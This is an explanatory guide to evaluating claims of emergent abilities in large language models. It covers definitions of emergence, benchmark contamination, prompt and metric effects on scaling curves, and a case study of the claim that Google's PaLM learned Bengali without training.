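# How to check claims of emergent AI abilities against the evaluations behind them

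## What a claim of emergence says and what an evaluation can show

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its developers choose the data and the training method but do not program its particular skills, and they discover much of what it can do by testing it after training. An emergence claim is a statement that a model has an ability that is new, sudden, unexpected or not trained for. AI companies make such claims when they launch models and usually support them with an evaluation, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

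Suppose a company makes a typical claim of emergence: "With no special training, our new model has suddenly learned to reason logically, which no earlier model could do." It backs the claim with a score of 80% on a set of logic puzzles. The claim contains five assertions, and the score is direct evidence about only one of them, the presence of the ability.

| Part of the claim | What it asserts here | Evidence it needs |
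|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model can solve logic puzzles | Scores well above guessing, on puzzles whose answers it has not met |
| Novelty | Earlier or smaller models cannot | The same test on those models, with equally good prompts and tools |
| Suddenness | The ability arrived in a jump | Scores from many model sizes, or from many saved stages of training |
| Untrained origin | Nobody taught it directly | A search of the training data, and a record of all later training |
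| Generality | The model can "reason logically", beyond these puzzles | Scores on different tests of the same ability |

Presence is usually the easiest part to establish. Novelty is harder because it depends on older models lacking the ability, and an older model's low score may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that training on written instructions helped models of roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and harmed models of 8 billion or fewer. They added that another team soon afterwards got the same instruction-following from smaller models of a different design.

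Two models are too few to show that an ability appears suddenly, since any two different scores look like a jump. Model families also leave wide gaps between sizes. Google's PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei granted that a finer series might show a smooth rise. But he argued that when scores stay flat up to some size and then climb, the climb still can't be predicted from the smaller models. Chance also affects when an ability appears. In the experiments of *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), abilities appeared abruptly during training, at points that varied with the random numbers used to start it, and larger models acquired them earlier and more often. A single training run at each size therefore cannot separate the effect of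 size from the effect of the starting numbers.

A test score does not show whether a model developed an ability without being trained for it, because that depends on what was in the training data. A high score on one kind of puzzle also does not show that the ability is general, since the model may have learned little beyond the patterns of that puzzle format.

### Rival meanings of "emergent"

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their definition combines novelty with suddenness, since they expect scores to stay near chance up to some model size and to be well above chance beyond it. Most technical discussion starts from their paper, which has more than 5,500 citations according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences.

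The definition doesn't mention training data. But Wei and colleagues also wrote that the tasks were "not explicitly included in pre-training", the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Wei later listed as a notable feature of emergent abilities that the trainer never specifies them and asks only for next-word prediction. Here "emergent" has come to mean "not explicitly trained for", but the evidence is still a graph of scores against model size, which compares small models with large ones and doesn't show what text they were trained on.

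The word is also used more loosely to mean only that an ability surprised somebody. This is a claim about people's expectations, so the evidence for it would be a forecast that the developers wrote down before training and that the result contradicted. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word even more broadly. It counts every ability of a neural network as emergent because developers discover these abilities rather than design them. This reasonably describes how the technology works, but there is nothing to check because it is true of every model.

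An older meaning comes from the study of complex systems, where the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" is a common reference. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains this meaning with fluids. A fluid consists of molecules, each with its own position and momentum, yet a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure are enough to predict how it flows. The bulk description is emergent because it is far simpler than the molecular one and still predicts the flow. Emergence in this sense requires neither a jump in performance nor a surprise. Krakauer and colleagues therefore require that a language model succeed at the task because of a new, simpler internal representation. A sudden gain alone does not qualify, because a program that works only once its last piece is in place also produces one.

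One candidate they discuss is OthelloGPT, a network that was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this example, because another study found that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they consider the evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves to be weak.

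An ordinary evaluation cannot meet this standard, because it records only outward behaviour. Its results can still show that the model solves the puzzles, but they don't justify calling the ability "emergent" in a press release. The standard is also not widely used. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci reviewed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with an ability appearing abruptly as models or their training data grow.

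### Whether anyone can show that an ability goes beyond the training data

Researchers seem to mean something else by emergence. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen reported a survey of 220 researchers and doctoral students in language technology in her lecture slides, *Facts on LLMs* (2025). Most took emergence to mean something close to generalisation, meaning that a model does more than the training data covered. Rogers has argued for several years that nobody has the means to establish emergence in that sense.

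Rogers makes the full argument in *Position* (2023), a paper she wrote with Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. The paper considers the definition that a property is emergent if the model was not exposed to training data for it. Proving this would require showing that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's answers. Outsiders cannot begin to do so for a commercial model whose data is secret. If the data is public, they can look through it, but they have no method for working out how much evidence, and of what kinds, a particular answer is based on.

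Newly written test questions may still closely resemble text in a model's training data without anybody noticing, because comparisons of test and training data catch little beyond exact matches. Rogers and Luccioni point to earlier work on three popular question-answering benchmarks, where about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with a language model's training data. Developers may also have text that no web search would find, including the hard cases that researchers typed into earlier models. In a 2023 talk, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers summed up the state of the evidence: "we have not in fact established the existence of any such properties".

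A company could instead make the weaker claim that its developers knew of no training for the ability. Rogers and Luccioni reply that, in this sense of emergence, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. They give the example of ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves, which they say are to be expected because the web contains so many chess transcripts.

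One can object that the argument sets a standard no ability could meet, since a model that has read textbooks, forums and novels has some basis for almost anything. The disagreement is then about how close a training text must be to a task before the text counts as teaching it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) propose a workable criterion in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*: a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. They looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. For each test question, software found the training texts closest in meaning, and a second language model judged whether they were equivalent to the question.

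Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for all of those in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. They then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, while accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles did not change. The detective puzzle result is weak evidence that the gains fail to carry over, because the model was close to guessing on those puzzles from the start, and in the Python experiment the gains did carry over to a related test. They conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but do not call them illusory.

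Their work partly answers Rogers. If the training data is open, outsiders can catch a false claim that an ability arose without training for it, but they can't confirm a true one. The search covered all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1% of its pre-training text, so even when it finds nothing, the rest of that text could contain a match.

### How an evaluation makes a number

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It describes a test protocol as a series of decisions about which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. Each of these decisions can change the result.

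The task set comes first. For the invented company, it might be 200 logic puzzles with four options each, standing in for "logical reasoning" as a whole. If the training data includes the test's questions or answers, the test is contaminated. One of Olmo 3's later training sets contained exact copies of about half the questions in a logic test called ZebraLogic, an error its makers have since fixed. A test can also become too easy to distinguish between models. If five models all score between 97% and 99%, the benchmark is saturated and their order means little.

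The prompt is the text the model receives, including instructions and any worked examples. Prompt sensitivity is how much the score changes when the wording, format or examples change but the task does not. For example, a model might drop from 80% to 65% when the answer options are labelled with numbers instead of letters. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares several public versions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The versions differ in whether they tell the model to think step by step and in temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters each answer. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, the standard error, the typical size of the variation due to chance, is about three percentage points, so a spread of that size is no evidence of a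 real difference.

Many tests also use a scaffold, which is the software, tools and instructions that surround the model. A scaffold might let the model run code and check a puzzle's solution before submitting it. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

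The tester then decides how many answers to sample from the model. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a puzzle on one try in ten will usually fail it at k = 1 but usually pass at k = 10.

A metric turns a model's answers into a score, such as the percentage of puzzles solved. The exact match metric gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model is asked for 15 + 23, the answers 37 and -2.591 both score zero. Wei, who gives this example, thinks they should. Researchers disagree about how far such metrics create the sudden jumps on benchmark curves.

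Finally, the score needs a baseline to compare it with. Guessing would solve 25% of the four-option puzzles, so 30% would be a weak score and 80% a strong one. For claims about what later training added, the right baseline is the base model, which is the same model after only its initial training on text. Reinforcement learning, a common kind of later training, rewards successful outputs, such as correct puzzle solutions, so that they become more likely. If the base model already solves 70% of the puzzles and the model solves 80% after reinforcement learning, that training has added ten points but has not created the ability.

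### Why honest numbers differ

A launch announcement tends to give one headline figure. The system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks, can also include the test conditions. It might list 80% on the puzzles with code tools and 71% without. An outside tester using a standard scaffold might get 74%. All three figures can be correct because they were measured under different conditions.

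Testers often have different aims. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same scoring rules for every model. But it accepts that prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find the best a model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its limits. A developer usually wants the model's best score, while an outside group that ranks many models has more use for one fixed setup.

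Other differences are unintended results of engineering. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of trouble with the test infrastructure. Anthropic found that memory limits affect results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Under strict limits, a momentary spike in memory use can end a task that would otherwise have succeeded, while the public leaderboard's setup allows brief overruns. No settled standard exists to remove such differences. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

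Developers seem to inflate scores deliberately only rarely, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of the scores agreed closely. When an outside score is lower, the outside test may be at fault. Independent groups often reach open models through companies that host them, and Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty answers, cut long ones short or ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. When Epoch AI compared hosts, it counted failed requests as wrong answers, so the same model scored lower on an unreliable service.

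## Sudden jumps on benchmark curves and the choice of metric

The idea that language models gain abilities in sudden jumps comes largely from a set of graphs that Wei and colleagues published in 2022. They plotted the scores of models from five families on each task against the computation used to train each model. On eight tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing for a long stretch as computation increased, then rose steeply.

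One of the eight tasks tested arithmetic by having models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. Another task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects such as law, history and mathematics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

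Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the company's PaLM model to argue that scale alone can produce an ability that seemed out of reach. Their example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. Wei and colleagues also called tasks that models still fail "prime candidates for future emergence".

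The PaLM result shows that the largest model had an ability that smaller ones lacked, at least with the prompts used. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because the next-largest PaLM model was trained with only about a tenth of the computation. Abilities also did not appear at a fixed model size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, but LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this.

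"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also warns that exact match, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, could have hidden gradual progress in its own graphs until that progress was nearly complete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. But the paper considers the metric at best a partial explanation for the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there are no partly correct answers.

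### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) expressed this doubt as a calculation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. If a correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the probability that the whole answer is right is p^L.

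A model that gets each token right half the time will get a five-token answer fully correct about 3% of the time. At 80% per token the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. If the metric instead counts wrong tokens, the expected number of errors in an answer of L tokens is L × (1 − p), where p is the per-token accuracy, so it falls linearly as p rises.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | 5-token answers fully right | 20-token answers fully right |
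|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

The longer the answer, the longer the exact-match score stays near zero and the more steeply it climbs afterwards. A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95% goes from almost never getting a 20-token answer entirely right to doing so about one time in three.

Model size enters the calculation through the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so p is about exp(−loss) and exact-match accuracy is about exp(−L × loss). Average loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a five-token answer, a loss of 1 per token gives an accuracy of 0.7%. Halving the loss three times raises the accuracy to 8%, then 29%, then 54%. A graph of accuracy with few models on it would show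 a flat start and a sharp rise, even though nothing sudden happens in the model at any of these steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a one may well get the next digit wrong too. When errors cluster like this, fully correct answers are more common than p^L predicts. If the tokens in an answer are either all right or all wrong, exact-match accuracy equals p and there is no distortion. So the formula shows that exact match can produce an apparent jump, but only experiments can show whether it did so for a particular task.

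Small tests make the problem worse. If a model's true accuracy is 0.5% and the test has 100 questions, the chance of scoring exactly zero is 0.995^100, or about 61%. With 1,000 questions, it is below 1%. A zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3%, so several models can score zero even while their true accuracy is improving.

Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument, since the answer is a single letter. The usual score gives one point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and nothing otherwise, so a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. This explains a jump on one question. The average over a whole test jumps only if many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model size, and the argument doesn't explain why they would.

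### Three tests of the metric objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first had four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers four or five digits long jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

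The claim of a sudden new ability fails for GPT-3's arithmetic, because rescoring the same four models that had produced the apparent jump removed it. Four models are still weak evidence that any curve is smooth, especially with a gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at where jumps appear across BIG-Bench. At most five of its 39 metrics showed any sign of one. Exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score together accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because a metric used for many tasks will show many jumps for that reason alone. Schaeffer's team also rescored LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks where its performance had appeared to jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities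 for the options are from the truth.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns about searching for striking curves. BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so some combinations will show a jump by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million. Its own figures multiply to about 90,000, but the warning holds for that number too.

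Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. They got the same effect with networks that recognise handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

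The effect also occurs in newer models. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) gave a range of current models problems whose answers had several fields, all of which had to be right. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until a single model scored much higher, while a graded score rose smoothly. They also calculated how much extra scale each added field requires. For example, if errors fall with the square root of scale, a model needs 16 times the scale to pass the same threshold on four-field answers as on one-field answers.

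### When only a fully correct answer is useful

Wei accepts that some jumps vanish under a softer metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. He argues that a nearly correct answer is often worthless, as with 15 + 23, and that researchers should measure what they want because they will optimise whatever they measure. This is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness. A company that says its model has become reliable enough to do sums can fairly cite an exact-match score, but the score doesn't support the further claim that something abrupt happened inside the model.

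Wei also offers counterexamples. On a task that involves converting text from the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve itself has a large kink. On some other BIG-Bench results, metrics that give partial credit still rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. He also answers the objection that the graphs look abrupt only because they plot computation on a logarithmic axis. When he replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained.

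His examples show that changing the metric does not smooth every curve, but there are only a few of them. Later researchers tested the point with many more models.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous score

A continuous score can take any value in a range, so it shows small improvements that a right-or-wrong score misses. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored almost the same.

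Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, and the turning point remained under both.

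One of these was the Brier score, which their analysis shows can improve without the model getting better at picking the right answer. For a question with four options, the score adds up the squared errors in the four probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always gives option A 100% scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5 if A is right a quarter of the time. The second model could therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score did improve before the turning point, but it never got below 0.75, the score for giving every option 25%. This weakens the LaMDA result as well, since a smoothly improving Brier score may partly reflect less overconfidence.

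Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually after the turning point, so the curve bends rather than jumps. They did not try continuous scores on the maths problems, so the metric objection still applies there. The figure of 2.2 depends on their data and way of splitting text into tokens, so readers can't use it to judge another company's model.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models with a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. With this score, the curve for a set of questions in Persian became smooth, but a sharp rise remained on MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic test. Test size cannot explain MMLU's flat stretch either, because with 14,042 questions, chance would move a guessing model's score by less than one percentage point up or down.

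Wu and Lo also offer an explanation for the flat stretch. They sorted the questions by how badly the smaller models had done on them. On the easiest questions, performance first improved with scale, then worsened, then improved again. On the hardest, it worsened and then improved. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to improve again, and then the overall score rose sharply.

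One of their hard questions asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned 18% probability to the right option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to the opposite direction, which would be correct without the "doesn't". Learning to answer the simpler question, without the negation, made them worse at this one. So models can change a good deal while their average score stays flat.

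### Smooth averages and lucky training runs

A smooth curve can also hide real jumps. If a model learns each of a hundred small skills abruptly, but at different times, its average performance will improve smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by tracking the loss on individual examples throughout training. They split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved, then grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time and along the same direction.

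In a test of the method, a small model learned to add three-digit numbers. The plain loss curves were enough to separate the skills of getting each digit position right. The finer method also identified the skill of carrying a digit, which the plain curves did not show separately. These breakthroughs happened during one model's training, so they are not evidence that a larger model gains an ability that a smaller one lacks. They do show that a smooth curve of average loss, or of another continuous score, does not prove that learning was smooth.

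Chance can also affect whether a curve shows a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. They then tested the models on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to do the longer sums and others mostly unable to. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rose fairly gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could therefore see either a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

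To rule out the metric as the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained. In these experiments, each model either had the skill or lacked it, but there was no single size at which models acquired it. A model needed at least three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, to have any chance of success. The size at which most models succeeded was larger.

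Repeating the experiment with full-sized language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a 500-million-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset its final layers at random and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most of the models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. Models with three times as many parameters already did so at 10%.

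The abrupt change in this experiment was mostly in the model's ability to follow the test's format, not in its knowledge of law or history. This also suggests why scores on many multiple-choice questions can jump at the same time, since a model that can't use the format fails them all, whatever it knows. But resetting the last layers of a finished model only roughly approximates training a new one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes other work in which most repeated runs gained abilities at similar stages of training, although a few differed substantially.

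Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. This reading of the evidence is fair but not entirely independent, because Naomi Saphra is an author of their survey and of both the Zhao and the Kangaslahti papers. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

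### Why a smooth score may still not give a forecast

If a smooth measure such as the probability of the correct answer improves predictably with scale, we should be able to forecast when the benchmark score will rise. Wei called this an open question in his reply. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, a group that included all three writers of the 2023 "mirage" paper, took it up in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They found that on multiple-choice tests, the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score weaken the predictable relationship with scale.

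Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If it spreads the remaining 60% evenly over three wrong options, each gets 20% and the model answers correctly, but if it puts 50% on one of them, it answers wrongly. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each option, right or wrong, will change as models grow.

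Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much the choice of metric weakens the relationship between performance and training computation in five families of models, including versions saved partway through training. For each question in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they calculated how closely the two were correlated. When they measured performance by the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they considered only how the probability compared with those of the other options. Scoring the answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

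Using the Brier score did not solve the prediction problem, because the score also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. Averaging over many questions did not solve it either, since shifts between wrong options do not cancel out as random errors do. A score can rise smoothly in hindsight and still be hard to predict beforehand, which qualifies the 2023 paper's claim that continuous metrics can make curves predictable.

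Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the size at which scores began to rise sharply, and averaged the two to predict the scores of larger models. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this captured the rise better than fitting a standard S-shaped curve to accuracy. But they found where the rise began by looking at the completed graph, and they chose the form of their curves to suit the patterns they had seen, advantages that a forecaster with only the small models would not have.

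Barez and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers give small models extra training on the task itself. The ability then shows up earlier, and they use the size of the shift to predict whether the ability will appear in models with up to four times as much training computation. That range is useful for planning the next model, but it is short compared with the tenfold gap between PaLM's two largest versions. A company may therefore be right to call a jump unpredictable even if a better metric would make the curve smooth.

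### What to ask for when a company reports a jump

Suppose a company reports that its old model solved none of 100 problems and its new one solved 40. This is good evidence that the new model can do something the old one rarely could, but the company needs to supply three more things to claim that the ability appeared suddenly.

A continuous score for the same answers can help show whether a sudden jump came from the metric. For sums, this could be the number of wrong digits. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct option is more informative than the Brier score alone, and the company making the claim should state what a model with no knowledge would score. If the old model already got most digits right, the jump came from the metric. If its continuous score was also no better than guessing, the claim of emergence is stronger.

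The graph should also have error bars, which show how far each score could move by chance. The old model scored zero, but its true success rate could be as high as about 3%. On a four-option test with 100 questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 17% and 33%, so real progress may not show up in a line that looks flat at chance level. These error bars account only for the choice of questions. Measuring the effect of luck in training would take several training runs at each size, which is rarely affordable for large models, so a jump based on one run per size deserves some caution.

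Most of all, a reader should look for scores from models of intermediate size, trained on similar data and tested with the same prompts. If the company has none, scores from checkpoints of the new model can partly substitute, although they show how the ability developed during training, not how it depends on size.

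## Google's claim that its model learned Bengali untrained

On 16 April 2023, the American television programme "60 Minutes" reported that a Google AI program had learned Bengali without being trained to. Within days, researchers pointed out that the training data contained Bengali. Outsiders can seldom check such claims, but Google had published enough about the training data for them to check this one.

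### Who said what

The strongest wording came from CBS, not Google. In the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley says in narration that a program "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Fox News reported that the TV programme's Twitter account made the same claim, saying "it was never trained to know".

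Directly after the narration, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that with "very few amounts of prompting" the model "can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google was trying to reach a thousand languages. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then called AI a "black box" that its developers don't fully understand. Neither man said on air that the training data lacked Bengali, but the editing made their remarks seem to confirm the narration.

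Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* misattributed Pelley's sentence to Pichai and identified the model as Bard, Google's chatbot. Rev's time-stamped *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* labels the sentence as the narrator's. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the segment was about PaLM, a separate model whose technology Google later built into Bard.

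Pichai had made a narrower claim a year earlier. In a speech at Google's developer conference, he showed PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in Bengali and English (Pichai, 2022). PaLM then correctly answered new questions in Bengali about the national song of Bangladesh and popular pizza toppings in New York. He called the first answer "not that surprising", because one would expect that information to exist in Bengali. He was impressed instead that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" (sentences paired with their translations), and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate.

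### The Bengali in PaLM's training data

Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens of text in 124 languages, about 22% of it not in English, according to *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024). Margaret Mitchell, a Hugging Face researcher who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, checked Google's PaLM paper and found that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data, BuzzFeed News reported.

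The share is small, but 0.026% of 780 billion tokens is about 203 million. The Daily Beast gives a similar figure, 194 million, from the datasheet that Google published with the model. Even if each Bengali word took four tokens, this would be about 50 million words, or 500 books of 100,000 words each. Fox News printed a share of 0.006%, which would still be 47 million tokens.

Mitchell also explained that two examples in a prompt can't teach a model a language, but they can lead it to use the Bengali it has already learned. Measurements published a month later by Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, support her explanation. When they asked PaLM to translate English sentences into Bengali, 66.5% of its answers were in Bengali if the prompt gave the language's name in English, compared with 99.5% if it gave the name in Bengali. Changing how the name was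 written taught PaLM no Bengali, so the model must have learned the language already.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to both Manyika's sentence and the narration. She called "all of Bengali" an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim" and asked what it meant and how anyone had tested it. Manyika cited no test on air, but Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, reported a translation test using 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. With five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 35.4 from Bengali into English and 47.2 from French. It could therefore translate Bengali encyclopaedia sentences, though less well than French ones. The test did not cover conversation, dialects or poetry.

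Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM in Bengali. He said PaLM was trained to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions, and that it "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". CBS did not reply on the record to BuzzFeed News, and neither CBS nor Google answered Fox News.

### Translations that nobody added on purpose

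Post's defence still depends on what was in PaLM's training data. Web pages often contain the same text in two languages, so a model's training data can include translations even if its developers never add any deliberately. Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's training data for such translations.

The researchers divided the data into single documents, or fragments of up to 2,048 tokens, and used a program to label the language of each token. They counted a text as bilingual if it contained at least ten consecutive tokens in English and at least five consecutive tokens in one of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the texts qualified. They read 100 of the English–French texts and found translations in about a fifth. Many of the rest contained conversations in two languages, foreign book titles or unrelated passages from the same web page.

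To find translations automatically, the researchers split the bilingual texts into sentences and ran them through a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Sentences that mean the same thing get similar numbers, whatever their language. They matched each sentence in whichever language the text used less with the most similar sentence in the other language. They kept the pair if it was similar enough and passed simple checks, such as neither sentence being more than twice as long as the other.

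Briakou and colleagues report more than 30 million translation pairs, although their counts for each language add up to about 28 million. French had 6.6 million and Bengali had 43,046. Automatic matching makes mistakes, probably more in less common languages, and the researchers tested the quality of the pairs only for French. The French pairs were almost as useful for training a translation system as the same number from a standard collection. But Pichai's statement could be true only if all 43,046 Bengali matches were wrong. The search also missed translations of single words and phrases.

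The researchers then tested how much such pairs matter. They trained new models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a sample of PaLM's data, rather than retraining PaLM itself, which has 540 billion. They also trained models of the same sizes after replacing the texts that contained translations, 0.5% of the training examples, with other bilingual text. The table shows average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

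| Model size | Examples in the prompt | Trained with translations | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | None | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

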